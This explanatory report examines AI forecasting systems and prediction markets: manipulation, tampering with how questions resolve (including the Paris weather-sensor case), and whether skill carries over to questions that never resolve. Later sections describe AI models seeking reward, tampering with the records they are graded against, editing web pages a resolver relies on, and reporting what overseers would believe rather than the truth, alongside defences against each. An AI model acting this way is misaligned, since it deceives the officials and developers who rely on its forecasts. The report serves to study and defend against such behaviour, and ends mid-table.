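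The traders also wrote private notes to themselves, and in half the markets they could post public comments. In those markets the private notes averaged 83.5 words and the public comments 40. The notes may be longer partly because they had to justify each trade, so Galanis had another language model check whether each comment revealed, withheld or contradicted the trader's signal. Traders withheld or lied more often on the harder problems. They also did so more often after reading a summary of earlier results, when the gap in length was about 15 words wider.

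A trader who will trade again can profit from hiding a signal, but these traders did not seem to plan this well. They became more truthful in rounds 3, 6 and 9, the possible final rounds of a market, even when they knew the market had nine rounds. The first two traders did not become noticeably more truthful on their last turns, when being truthful could no longer reduce their profits. Allowing comments did not make prices more accurate.

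### A thousand copies of one model

In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) found that copies of the language model Llama 3.1 8B tended to be wrong on the same questions, with a correlation of 0.70 between their errors. By the same formula as for questions that share a cause, ten copies in a market are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and increasing the number to a thousand still gives the equivalent of about 1.4.

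The figure for a thousand copies is an extrapolation, because the largest market tested had 40. The results up to that size fit the formula. Markets with 5 to 40 copies chose the right answer 66.0% to 69.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single copy. Mixing different model families lowered the correlation to 0.40, which makes ten forecasters equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones.

Part of the correlation comes from training models to give answers that people or other models prefer. In one family of models, this training raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 in a small version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a larger one. However, the questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, where models are especially likely to share mistakes. The study also used models that are small by current standards and did not test forecasts of future events, so the correlation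 among today's best forecasting systems could be quite different.

Preseen's other cofounder, Veniamin Veselovsky, told the Hürriyet Daily News that AI forecasting systems will soon dominate consumer prediction markets. If many of those systems use the same few models, a busy market may contain much less independent evidence than one would expect from its number of traders. The official might then check an AI system's forecast against a market price that came from the same model. Someone with different evidence can profit from the systems' shared mistakes, but needs enough money to move the price. Begin and colleagues suggest that exchanges consider disclosing how much of the trading comes from each model, which could help.

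### Pushing the price on purpose

A grain trader might push down the market price to make the ministry believe that a ban is unlikely. This is different from tampering with the event or its recorded answer. Suppose the true chance of a ban is 80% and the trader pushes the price from 80% to 50% in a market with b = 100. The trader gains $91.6 if there is no ban and loses $47.0 if there is one, for an average loss of $19.3. Anyone who knows the true chance can expect to gain that $19.3 by pushing the price back to 80%.

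Manipulators therefore pay other people to correct them. Begin and colleagues cite a 2009 theoretical result by Hanson that manipulation can even make prices more accurate by attracting informed traders. But this protection only works if somebody knows the truth and is paying attention. If nobody does, the grain trader has misled the ministry for an average of $19.3, which is trivial compared with the profit from a shipload of wheat. Raising b makes it more expensive to manipulate prices, but also to correct mistakes.

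Field evidence suggests that price corrections can be slow. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), as summarized by Galanis, randomly pushed prices up or down in 817 prediction markets and found that the effect was still present after 60 days. Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, adds that Rasooly and Rozzi found markets with less trading easier to manipulate. The ministry's specialized questions would probably attract little trading.

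Wealthy traders can also move busy markets. Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, mention a French trader's $45 million bet on Donald Trump in 2024, which temporarily raised Trump's odds on Polymarket. Such a bet can be sincere, and this one won. Smart and colleagues simulated a market with 100 well-informed traders and one rich trader who always overvalued one side by about ten percentage points. The rich trader needed about 40% of all the money in the market to distort the price meaningfully.

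That threshold is less reassuring than it sounds. By the researchers' approximate formula, the error in the price equals the rich trader's share of the money times the amount by which that trader overvalues the contract. With 40% of the money and a ten-point overvaluation, the error is only four points. A manipulator who traded as though a 50% event were certain would need only 8% of the money to cause the same error. The simulated traders also received new information about the truth at every step, which real traders may not get.

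Distortions lasted longer when the other traders learned slowly or based their opinions heavily on the market price. AI systems that stay close to the price they see, as many entrants on ForecastBench do, could also prolong distortions. Markets may still resist bad actors better than debate does. When Begin and colleagues told nine of ten agents to work against the truth, a market produced the right answer 59.6% of the time and a debate 44.0%. Accurate agents gradually gained influence in the market because they kept their winnings from earlier questions.

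### Why distant questions get poor prices

Traders who bet on a distant event can't use that money for anything else until the market resolves or they sell. Suppose everyone agrees that an event has a 5% chance of happening within two years, and a safe investment pays 4% a year, or about 8% over the two years. If a contract that pays $1 when the event happens costs 10 cents, betting against the event costs 90 cents and pays back 95 cents on average, a return of less than 6%. Traders earn more from the safe investment, so they have no reason to correct the price even though they know it is twice what it should be.

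In this example, betting against the event beats the safe investment only if the price is above 12.2 cents, and betting on it does so only if the price is below 4.6 cents. Between those prices, neither bet beats the safe investment, so the price can stay where it is. The range extends much further above 5% than below it, so prices tend to be too high for unlikely events and too low for likely ones. For the question about US respiratory infections in 2040, the range is so wide that even if everyone knew the chance was 7%, a price of 46% would not make it worthwhile to bet against the event.

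Maresca cites Page and Clemen's 2013 study of 1,787 real markets, which found errors of 4.7 to 10.9 percentage points when more than 100 days remained. Kalshi and Polymarket now pay interest on open bets, at 3.25% and 4% when Maresca wrote in February 2026. Too few long markets had resolved to show whether interest helps, so Maresca simulated 400 markets, each with ten traders based on GPT-5.2. The true probability was 5% or 95%, and each trader saw 200 random draws from it. The event resolved after either four days or two years, and traders could put their money in safe or risky investments instead.

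| Market | Average error of final price | Share of wealth in the market | Gap between buying and selling prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four days, no interest | 2.0 points | 74.9% | 1.3 points |
| Two years, no interest | 2.8 points | 16.9% | 2.7 points |
| Four days, with interest | 2.0 points | 74.4% | 1.1 points |
| Two years, with interest | 2.1 points | 61.6% | 2.3 points |

The longer wait added 0.72 points to the average error, and interest removed about 83% of that. The effect on participation was much larger. More money in the market could make prices harder to manipulate, although Maresca did not test this. Interest did not clearly narrow the gap between buying and selling prices at the end of trading.

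The added error was only about an eighth of the six points that Maresca's theoretical model predicted. One possible reason is that observers of real markets confuse the effect of a long wait with the difficulty of forecasting distant events. The simulation kept the evidence equally good in both cases and gave it to the traders for free. Interest compensates traders for tying up their money, but it doesn't pay them to research what hospitals will look like in 2040. They can sell before the question resolves if the price moves their way, but that profit depends on what other traders come to believe, and those beliefs could be wrong.

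## Recorded cases of tampering with how a question resolves

Someone with money on a question can change the answer instead of predicting it. A grain trader who has bet on an export ban could persuade the exporting country's government to impose one, which changes the event, or arrange a false entry in the official gazette, which changes the record. If the government imposes an export tax instead, the trader could press whoever resolves the question to count the tax as a ban. The answer would then be wrong even though nobody had tampered with the event or the record. Most recorded cases involve tampering with the record, and many come from betting on the weather.

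### The sensor at Charles de Gaulle airport

Until April 2026, Polymarket settled bets on the day's highest temperature in Paris using a single weather station at Charles de Gaulle airport, owned by the national weather service, Météo-France. On the evening of 6 April, the station's reading jumped to about 22°C after averaging 18°C that afternoon, according to *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*, a CNN report by Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim (2026). A Polymarket user won $14,000. The Greek newspaper Ta Nea reports in *Polymarket* (2026) that the winning account was only a few days old.

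The temperature reading jumped again on 15 April. The air was already cooling when the reading rose from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes and the humidity plunged, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026). One trader had bet that 18°C would not be the day's highest temperature, so any large enough false reading would win the bet. NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) gives the stake as $119, about 20 times the trader's usual bet, and the profit as $21,398. These figures imply a price of about half a cent for a contract that paid $1, which put the probability of an 18°C high above 99%.

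The case for tampering is strong but circumstantial. No other station in the area recorded the second spike, and two meteorologists said that natural causes could hardly explain the readings. After its technicians inspected the station, Météo-France complained to the airport police that someone had interfered with an automated data system. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Someone allegedly used a hairdryer to rig Polymarket weather bets* (2026), the agency cited "physical findings" on an instrument but did not describe them. The hairdryer is a theory from online forums. The sensor would have been easy to reach because it stood beside a public road, behind a one-metre fence and with no camera on it, according to Clubic's *L’arnaque la plus improbable de 2026* (2026).

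The cybercrime unit of the Paris prosecutor's office opened an investigation on 4 May. France's gambling regulator, the ANJ, wrote only that sensors "may have been hacked" in *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026). According to CommentCaMarche's *C'est terminé pour Polymarket* (2026), the investigation also drew attention to Polymarket's lack of identity checks, which makes it harder to connect a winning account with a person. The regulator ordered internet providers to block the site in July. The possibility of manipulated bets was one of its reasons, according to Kar-Gupta's *France blocks access to Polymarket website* (2026). Polymarket says it is in dialogue with the prosecutors. On 21 August, Boursorama's *Polymarket conteste son interdiction en France* still called the manipulation "presumed", and the accounts published by then did not identify a culprit or confirm a method.

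Polymarket paid the winners and, according to Ta Nea, did not reverse the payments. On 19 April it switched to a sensor at another airport, Le Bourget, without announcing the change. The payout followed Polymarket's rules, because the contract depended on the temperature recorded at the original station, which was 22°C. Those rules also lowered good forecasters' scores. Anyone who agreed with the market on 15 April would have had a log score of about −5.2 on that question instead of almost zero, enough to lower their average over a hundred questions by 0.05.

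### Bribed officials and a threatened journalist

Gamblers have tampered with weather records for more than a century. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The real-world consequences of gambling on the weather*, the historian Jamie Pietruska quotes an 1871 newspaper report that speculators sometimes blocked the pipes of rain gauges. In the 1920s, gamblers in St. Louis and other US cities offered weather officials bribes of up to $1,000 to falsify the hourly temperatures that newspapers printed. Some in St. Louis altered the figures while messenger boys were carrying them to the newspapers. In response, the Weather Bureau asked newspapers to refuse any report with erasures.

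A question's resolution can also depend on a news story. Insurance Journal mentions an Israeli journalist's claim that Polymarket users pressed him to change a story about missile strikes outside Jerusalem. In *Hacking Polymarket*, the security expert Schneier (2026) states as fact that gamblers threatened a journalist because a bet depended on his story, but he gives no details.

This kind of tampering is riskier for the gambler than heating a sensor, because a journalist can refuse and tell the public. But a journalist who gave in would mislead every reader of the story as well as the people who bet on it. Reporters also become resolvers without choosing to, when someone else writes a question that names their newspaper as a source. Strangers then have a financial interest in the reporters' wording.

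### People who control the event

The clearest example of changing the event was harmless and public. In October 2025, Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, ended a call with investors by reading out words that people had bet would come up on the call. Because he had said the words, the bets resolved correctly, and no check of the record could have found anything wrong.

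More serious interference is so far mainly a worry. Boursorama reports that US senators, alarmed by bets on the Los Angeles wildfires of January 2025, warned that people might be tempted to start fires to win, though they were not describing a known case of arson.

Insider trading is a different problem from tampering. NPR mentions a trader who made more than $500,000 by betting on the removal of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. A trader with advance knowledge may be breaking the law, but the bet moves the price towards the truth, which helps an official who only wants an accurate forecast. An insider who can also decide whether or when the event happens is a greater risk to that official.

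### Disputed answers and ordinary mistakes

People can agree on what happened and still disagree about how a question should resolve. In summer 2025, Polymarket had to settle whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had worn a suit before July. He had attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket and trousers that many news reports called a suit. Polymarket sends such disputes to a vote among the owners of a crypto token called UMA, who decided the answer was no. Token owners can also bet on the questions they settle, so they may have a stake in the answer. That doesn't show that anyone voted dishonestly in this case, but the official should avoid resolvers with this conflict of interest.

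Many resolution problems don't involve cheating. Metaculus has annulled about 8% of its questions, cancelling them without scoring anyone. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) measured the errors of an automated resolver. Their system generated 1,499 questions in autumn 2025, and AI agents with web access resolved them in January 2026. Three copies of an agent based on Gemini 3 Pro looked up each answer, and an agent based on Claude Opus 4.5 settled any disagreements.

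An expert then checked 100 of the answers by hand and found four errors. Two were wrong yes/no answers, and two were questions the system should have annulled. The estimated error rate is 4.9%, with a 95% interval of 1.6% to 9.8%. The expert would have annulled three of the questions, all because the named source did not supply the data. In one case, a US government shutdown had stopped the data collection.

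The three agents disagreed on 131 of the 1,499 questions. If their mistakes had been independent, each agent would have been wrong about 3% of the time and a majority vote about 0.3% of the time. The actual error rate was probably much higher because the agents tended to make the same mistakes. The Gemini agents often relied on search-result snippets without checking the source, and on their own they would not have annulled any questions. FutureSearch's *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale*, a summary by the same team, adds that the agents had trouble confirming that something had not happened. This matters for export bans because an obscure order may not appear in search results. Checking by hand took 13 minutes per question, or about 325 hours for the whole set.

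Random mistakes do limited damage. Suppose a forecaster gives well-calibrated forecasts of 80% or 20% on 1,000 questions, and the resolver gets 20 of the answers wrong at random. The forecaster's expected Brier score worsens from 0.16 to about 0.167, still far better than the 0.25 it would get by always forecasting 50%. If the forecaster could choose the 20 wrong answers, it would pick questions it had missed and improve its score to 0.148. An official can therefore tolerate a few careless errors more easily than the same number of deliberate ones.

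### Whether AI systems might do this

The reports on these cases contain no allegation that an AI system altered the outcome of its own forecast, so the evidence about AI is indirect. The most relevant experiment, described in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), examined what models learn to aim for. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what they had been taught the grader wanted.

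Training on resolved questions grades a forecaster against the resolver's answer. If the forecaster optimizes only for the grade, it will behave differently from an honest one when it can predict the resolver's mistakes or change the record. The experiment tested neither situation, and siding with a grader is very different from falsifying a database. But it does suggest that developers should not assume a model trained on recorded answers aims for the truth rather than agreement with the record.

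The small number of known cases is only slightly reassuring, because a tournament question about a distant election or the price of oil gives an AI forecaster little chance to interfere. An AI agent that also sends emails, edits web pages or manages a ministry's records would have more chances to do so.

### When tampering pays

Suppose the ministry pays a forecaster $1,000 × (1 − Brier score). The forecaster said there was an 80% chance of a ban, and no ban came. It will receive $360, but if it can make the record show a ban, it will receive $960. Let c be the cost of tampering, d the chance that someone detects it, and L the loss on detection, such as a fine or the end of the contract. If detection also restores the true answer, tampering pays when

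(1 − d) × $600 > c + d × L

If tampering costs $100 and the chance of detection is 10%, L must be at least $4,400 to deter it. If the chance is 50%, $400 is enough.

The log score gives an overconfident forecaster more reason to cheat than the Brier score does. When a forecast of p turns out wrong, reversing the recorded answer improves the Brier score by 2p − 1, which is at most 1. It improves the log score by ln(p/(1 − p)), which has no upper limit and is 1.4 for a forecast of 80% and 4.6 for one of 99%.

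Betting can make the temptation much greater. At the price in the Paris case, a $119 stake with only a 1% chance of successful tampering would have had an expected payout of about $215, making it worth the risk if punishment is ignored. According to Ta Nea, the maximum penalty in France is seven years in prison and a fine of €300,000. The fine is more than ten times the trader's profit, so a one in ten chance of paying it in full would make the scheme unprofitable. A gambler with an anonymous account may think the chance of being fined is much lower.

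A long record is harder to corrupt than a single question. Over 30 questions, reversing the recorded answer to one question where an 80% forecast was wrong improves the average Brier score by 0.02. That is more than the gap of 0.017 between superforecasters and the best AI systems on ForecastBench in January 2026. Over 1,000 questions, a developer would have to reverse about 28 such answers to gain 0.017. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of detection, the developer would escape notice only about 5% of the time. A long record doesn't protect against a grain trader who wants to corrupt only one answer.

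Fines do not deter an AI model in training, where the only penalty is a worse score. Suppose a model can falsify the record after a missed 80% forecast, and the developer gives it the worst Brier score, 1, whenever it catches the model doing so. Leaving the record alone gives a score of 0.64. If the developer catches a fraction d of attempts, tampering gives an average score of 0.04 + 0.96d, which is lower, and therefore better, unless d is at least 62.5%. Below that rate, training will reinforce tampering if the model ever tries it. If the penalty is 10 instead of 1, the developer needs to catch only about 6% of attempts. A larger penalty doesn't affect the incentive for honest forecasts, provided the developer never wrongly accuses an honest model.

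### Protecting the answer

The most useful defence against a false reading is to use several independent sources. If Polymarket had used the median of three nearby stations, heating one could not have moved the result outside the range of the other two. Picking one of ten stations at random after the day ended would have been a much weaker defence, because someone who heated one station would still have had a 10% chance of success. At the same price, a $119 bet would have had an expected payout of about $2,150. Moving to Le Bourget left the bets dependent on a single sensor, as critics pointed out at the time.

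The sources must also be independent of each other. Five newspapers that repeat one agency report amount to one source, and three copies of an AI resolver are not much better. For the wheat question, the official could compare the gazette with customs data and shipping records. Digital signatures, a modern version of refusing reports with erasures, can show that nobody changed a figure after it left the sensor, but they would not reveal that someone had heated the sensor.

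Hiding the forecasts from the resolver prevents it from favouring a particular forecaster, but doesn't protect it from false evidence. Someone could tamper with the Paris sensor whether or not the resolver saw the bets, and the gamblers who allegedly pressed the Israeli journalist could tell him which answer they wanted. The official could make outside pressure harder by keeping the list of deciding sources sealed until the question resolves, although forecasters would then know less about what they were predicting.

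Precise criteria, fixed in advance, would have helped with the suit, and they stop a resolver from changing the meaning of a question after seeing who would win. But they can be too rigid. Polymarket's temperature rule was clear, yet it led to payment on a reading that was almost certainly false. The criteria should therefore name a backup source and say when to annul a question. The person who decides on annulments should not see the forecasts, because cancelling only the questions that a forecaster missed would improve its record as effectively as falsifying the answers.

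Delaying payment gives people time to notice a problem. French weather enthusiasts noticed the first spike the same evening, and news of Météo-France's complaint came out on 20 April, two weeks later. A three-week delay would have let Polymarket withhold both payouts, if its rules had allowed it to correct an answer. FutureWorld updates its AI models about a day after they make their forecasts, which leaves little time to find a false answer. Waiting a month would catch more false answers, but the models would learn more slowly.

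Restricting what the predictor can do protects against tampering by the predictor itself. A model that can only read a frozen archive and return a probability cannot edit a database or threaten a reporter, though its forecast may still influence people who read it. Live search is riskier, particularly if the model can also fill in forms, because it could edit a public web page that an automated resolver later treats as evidence. The official can give the system read-only access to the web and keep the recorded answers on a computer it cannot reach. These restrictions do not stop tampering by the system's developer or by a trader who has seen its forecast, so the ministry still needs several independent sources.

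## Evidence on generalization from checkable questions to questions that never resolve

Suppose the AI system has forecast export bans well for three seasons, on hundreds of questions with honest records. The official now asks it four other questions. Would bread have been cheaper last winter if the ministry had bought early? Will buying early this year keep prices down? Will the exporter still sell wheat abroad in 2050? Is it fair to outbid poorer countries for the same grain? The answer about 2050 is decades away, and no gazette will ever publish answers to the others.

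A system that does well on questions that resolve may still give unreliable answers to questions that never do. It may lack the skill, if what it learned from questions about export bans doesn't help with questions about 2050. It may also have the skill and still give a misleading answer, because scoring cannot penalize a false answer to a question that never resolves. Researchers have run several experiments on how far skill carries over, but the concern about misleading answers rests mostly on argument.

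### From conditional forecasts to causes

Conditional forecasts differ only slightly from ordinary ones. According to Astral Codex Ten, however, the AI systems that did worse on them in the Forecasting Research Institute's test did not seem to fully understand the questions. Experts at the institute expect gradual improvement and are preparing a new test.

Even accurate conditional forecasts can mislead an official who wants to know what a decision will cause. Suppose half of all seasons are dangerous, and the ministry can usually tell which ones.

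| Season | Chance that prices rise if the ministry buys early | Chance that prices rise if it waits | How often it buys early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Safe | 10% | 20% | 10% |

Buying early makes a price rise less likely in both dangerous and safe seasons. But the ministry mostly buys early when there is danger, so prices rise in 55% of the seasons when it buys early and 26% of those when it waits. A forecaster who reports 55% and 26% gets the best possible expected score, but an official who takes the difference to be the effect of buying early will conclude that it doubles the risk. If the ministry decided by tossing a coin, the accurate forecasts would be 35% for buying early and 50% for waiting, and the gap between them would be the true effect.

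FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* reports that Claude Opus 5 put the chance of an AI disaster causing more than $1 billion in damage at 62% if the United States legislated a pause on training frontier AI models before the end of 2026, and at 8% if it did not. The model gave such a law a 1.5% chance. Its reasoning was that only a severe shock could get the law passed so quickly, not that a pause would cause disasters.

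FutureSearch tries to fix this by telling its forecaster to imagine advising the decision maker in person and to treat each option as a separate hypothetical. It expects this to work when a single person supplies the background, makes the decision soon and cannot easily reverse it. The wheat purchase roughly meets those conditions. However, FutureSearch sells the forecasts, and its evidence for interpreting them causally is that the forecaster's reasoning looks like a good human adviser's.

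Another approach is to forecast every combination of the background conditions that might matter. Ten yes/no conditions have 1,024 combinations, far too many for a person to forecast but feasible for an AI system. Astral Codex Ten reports that at least one company tries something similar, but there are no studies of how well it works.

### Replaying a strategy game

Researchers could measure the effect of a change directly if they could run history with and without it. Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) do this in *ForecastBench-Sim* using Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which computer-controlled civilizations build cities, trade and fight. They save a game at turn 60, copy it, change one thing in the copy and let the game continue. A language model reads a report on the saved game and forecasts what will happen after the change. The researchers score its forecasts against the changed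 game with an ordinary proper scoring rule.

In pilots, Lee and colleagues tested two changes, switching a civilization's government to a republic and adding 500 gold to its treasury. For all nine models, forecasts that took account of the change were slightly closer to the result than forecasts that ignored it. In a separate check on Claude Opus 4.5, an "if" clause with no real content left the Brier score almost unchanged (0.165 against 0.169), but the switch to a republic worsened it to 0.360. Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was responding to the change and not just to the word "if". Still, 0.360 is worse than the score from always forecasting 50%. They describe the pilots as demonstrations and not as a full test.

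Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CivWorldBench*, ran a much larger version with 475 game worlds and eleven models. They compared each changed game with an unchanged copy, and also made placebo changes that should have almost no effect. One score measures whether a model predicted the right direction of an effect. Another measures the predicted size:

1 − (total error in the predicted effects / total size of the true effects)

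A perfect forecast scores 1, and predicting no effect scores 0. If a change adds 300 gold and the model predicts 700, the error is 400 and the score is −0.33. Any prediction of more than twice the true effect scores worse than predicting no effect.

| System | Ordinary forecasts | Direction of effects | Size of effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 0.37 | 0.16 | −0.25 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.34 | 0.23 | −0.35 |
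| Claude Opus 5 | 0.33 | 0.33 | −0.08 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.27 | 0.28 | −0.60 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with tools and a manual on the game | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.13 |
| Estimated best possible | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.39 |

In the first column, zero means no better than extending the trend, and in the second it means no better than chance. Ten of the eleven models beat chance on direction, but all eleven had negative scores on size. The main problem was overreaction. Most models changed their forecasts about as much for the placebos as for the real changes. GLM-5.3 was the best ordinary forecaster, yet it predicted direction only about half as well as Claude Opus 5.

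The manual helped a great deal, so not knowing how the game works explains much of the models' weakness. This is only mildly reassuring, because nobody can write a comparable manual for the exporter's politics. Newer models may also do better.

Li and colleagues then had four models advise an AI player. Kimi K3 was the best of the four at ordinary forecasting, but its advice lowered the player's score by an estimated 0.66 points compared with letting the player review its own plan. Advice from Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were better at judging hidden facts and the direction of effects, raised the score by 1.28 and 1.40 points. In one game, the player had treated a possible loss as certain. Claude Opus 5 corrected this and had the player spend its remaining gold on one fortified defender, which saved two cities. Four advisers are too few to establish a pattern, but the result is a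 reason not to choose an adviser by its forecasting rank alone.

It is unclear how far the game's results apply to the real world. Across 30 models, Lee and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.43 between scores in the game and scores on ForecastBench's dataset questions. Game scores correlated about as strongly with a general index of AI ability (0.48). The game's civilizations also follow fixed rules, whereas a real government can respond to a ministry in ways it has never tried before.

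### What training on outcomes carries over

*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* reports that training a model on resolved forecasting questions also improved its calibration on three standard tests of factual knowledge and scientific reasoning. The model's forecasts for questions reaching as far as 2028 became more consistent with one another, by 44% on one measure and 19% on another. These results are encouraging, although forecasts can be consistent and still be wrong.

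In the same experiments, training only on open-ended questions, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister, unexpectedly did not improve the model's forecasts on yes/no questions from Metaculus. The researchers had to add about 2,000 yes/no questions to the training set. If skill can fail to carry over between two formats of ordinary forecasting question, the official should not assume that it extends to questions about causes or about 2050.

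Training on market prices may generalize especially poorly. In one developer's informal experience, a model trained to predict prices in busy markets improves quickly on those questions but not on other types. This may be because busy markets attract a lot of online commentary, so the model learns to find other people's forecasts instead of making its own. This would not help with questions about an obscure export regulation that nobody has written about.

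### Growth that stops

Models that are better at short-range forecasts can also be worse at long-range ones. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) asked 28 language models to forecast quantities in the game Freeciv, such as the size of a treasury, by giving a range of values. They scored each range with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). At 30 turns ahead, more capable models tended to do better, with a rank correlation of 0.67 between general ability and forecasting performance. At 210 turns ahead, they tended to do worse, with a correlation of −0.42.

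This happens because capable models are better at detecting rapid growth and more likely to project it far into the future. If a war or a collapse stops the growth, the top of their range is much too high. In simulated epidemics that grew exponentially until a public-health measure stopped them, the correlation was −0.62. When the researchers replaced exponential growth with steady growth and kept the sudden drop, it was +0.61. Merrill and colleagues found the same reversal in records of 1,339 US measles seasons, where the correlation fell from 0.64 for forecasts two weeks ahead to −0.41 for forecasts twenty weeks ahead.

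Yes/no questions hide this failure. Suppose a grain price index stands at 100 and is rising by 10% a month. After three years at that rate, it would reach about 3,100. Two forecasters both give a 90% chance that the index will be above 120, but one puts the top of its range at 200 and the other at 3,000. If growth stops and the index ends at 150, both get the same excellent Brier score of 0.01. Only a score for the whole range shows that one of them allowed for a catastrophic price rise. In the Freeciv experiments, more capable models did better on yes/no questions even at the longest forecast horizon.

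Telling the models what the numbers represented helped in some cases. When they knew that the measles figures described an infectious disease, the correlation at twenty weeks rose from −0.50 to −0.08. Context did not help with hyperinflation, although the models usually recognised the episodes when asked. Forecasting Brazilian prices from the 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 noted that a currency reform might end the inflation but followed the trend anyway, and its central estimate was about seven million times too high. Food prices in an export crisis can behave the same way, so the official should ask for a full range of prices and test the system on past price spikes that ended.

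### Forecasts made 25 years ago

The best evidence on distant political events comes from human forecasters. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 people made in 1997. Both groups estimated the chance that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also estimated the chance that particular borders would change. The table gives Brier scores, so lower is better.

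| Question | Always predicting no change | Always giving the true base rate | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The base rate is a demanding benchmark because nobody in 1997 could have known how often these events would happen. Nuclear experts still clearly beat it. On average, they had given a 72% probability to countries that became declared nuclear powers within 25 years and 9% to the others. Experts on borders had no clear advantage over non-experts, although both groups beat the base rate.

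Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that this proves little. They chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, and the period was calm. The five "yes" answers on nuclear weapons at 25 years came from only three countries: India, Pakistan and North Korea. The participants were people, so the study provides no direct evidence about AI systems.

A single different event could have reversed some of the rankings. In 1997 the nuclear experts gave a 5% chance of nuclear war within ten years, against 13% from the non-experts. There was no such war, so the experts scored better. If one had broken out before 2007, the experts' average Brier score on the nuclear war questions would have been 0.85 and the non-experts' 0.73. The absence of war doesn't show whether the experts judged the risk better or the world was lucky.

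Records of ordinary forecasts are even less useful for judging forecasts of rare disasters. In *False Dichotomy Alert*, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers explain that the tournament that made superforecasters known used questions about events that experts had given a 10% to 90% chance. They add that nobody had tested whether the project's methods for selecting and training forecasters would work on extreme risks.

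When an event is rare, the worse forecaster can have the better score for years. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, a 2023 blog essay, gives the example of a catastrophe with a 2% chance each year. Until it happens, someone who says 0% every year will score better than someone who correctly says 2%. There is a 60% chance that it will not happen for 25 years, and the worse forecaster would stay ahead throughout.

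Old predictions are hard to use as extra evidence. Many are too vague to score, and Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, notes that reliable measurements may no longer exist by the time a forecast falls due. The forecast of a 7% chance that US respiratory infections would halve by 2040 could have this problem because, according to the forecasting system, the United States does not routinely count colds across the population.

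Astral Codex Ten describes the ideal test for AI as removing all knowledge of modern events from a model and then asking it to forecast them. A model trained only on text from before 1990 could make thousands of 25-year forecasts that a judge could score the same day. But developers would have to keep later editions and misdated documents out of the training data, and a model with less text to learn from might be a weaker forecaster than the one the official wants to use. All its forecasts would also concern the same 25 years.

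### The missed forecast about mathematics

AI progress is a clear case of good forecasters doing badly on an unfamiliar kind of question. AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in 2026, after top human and AI forecasters had given this a 5% chance. Their forecast has a Brier score of 0.90 and a log score of −3.0, while a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25 and −0.69.

One miss of this kind is weak evidence against the forecasters, because events with a true probability of 5% happen one time in twenty. But according to Astral Codex Ten, they have underestimated AI progress every year. Some experts reply that these misses count as one mistake. AI systems tend to improve at many tasks together, so anyone who underestimated them in general would miss on mathematics, programming and science at once.

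That reply works well for questions asked at the same time, but less well for successive years. In 2026 the forecasters already knew how their earlier forecasts had turned out. A forecaster who makes full use of the evidence should not keep missing in the same direction, because past misses are part of that evidence. If an error in either direction is equally likely each year, the chance of four underestimates in a row is 1 in 16. This is suggestive but not conclusive, particularly since people are more likely to compile lists of dramatic misses than of forecasts that came out about right.

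The habits that win ordinary forecasting tournaments may work less well on long-range questions. Superforecasters usually start from how often something has happened before and adjust a little, which works when the world changes slowly. The 2023 essay warned that a rule such as "things will change more slowly than you think" could serve forecasters well over months but mislead them over decades. In AI, people who relied on the single idea that more computing power would keep producing better models may have done better.

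There is no easy correction. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute told Astral Codex Ten that instructing an AI forecaster to assume fast AI progress makes it raise its estimates on every AI question without working out what the assumption implies.

This weakness can affect forecasts that seem unrelated to AI. In the respiratory forecast, the system called halving colds by 2040 an extraordinarily high bar "without transformative AI acceleration", so its 7% estimate depends partly on a judgment about AI progress. A forecast about wheat exports in 2050 could depend on the same judgment, because AI could lead to new crop varieties or cheaper ways of making food.

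### Reporting the truth or predicting the record

All these results concern skill. The main argument about honesty is in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), which describes a hypothetical AI system guarding a diamond in a vault that people watch through a camera. A thief might take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the lens. If people train the system to answer questions about the diamond and grade its answers by what they can see, it could learn to report what it knows, but it could equally well learn to predict what a person watching the camera would believe.

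The same thing could happen with foreign warehouses. Suppose the ministry trains two models on warehouses where inspectors weighed the grain, so the records are correct. One model estimates how likely a warehouse is to be full, and the other estimates how likely the ministry is to record it as full. The ministry then uses both on warehouses it sees only in photographs, where some owners have stacked a few sacks in front of an empty hall.

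| Warehouse | What is inside | What the ministry records | Truthful model | Record-predicting model |
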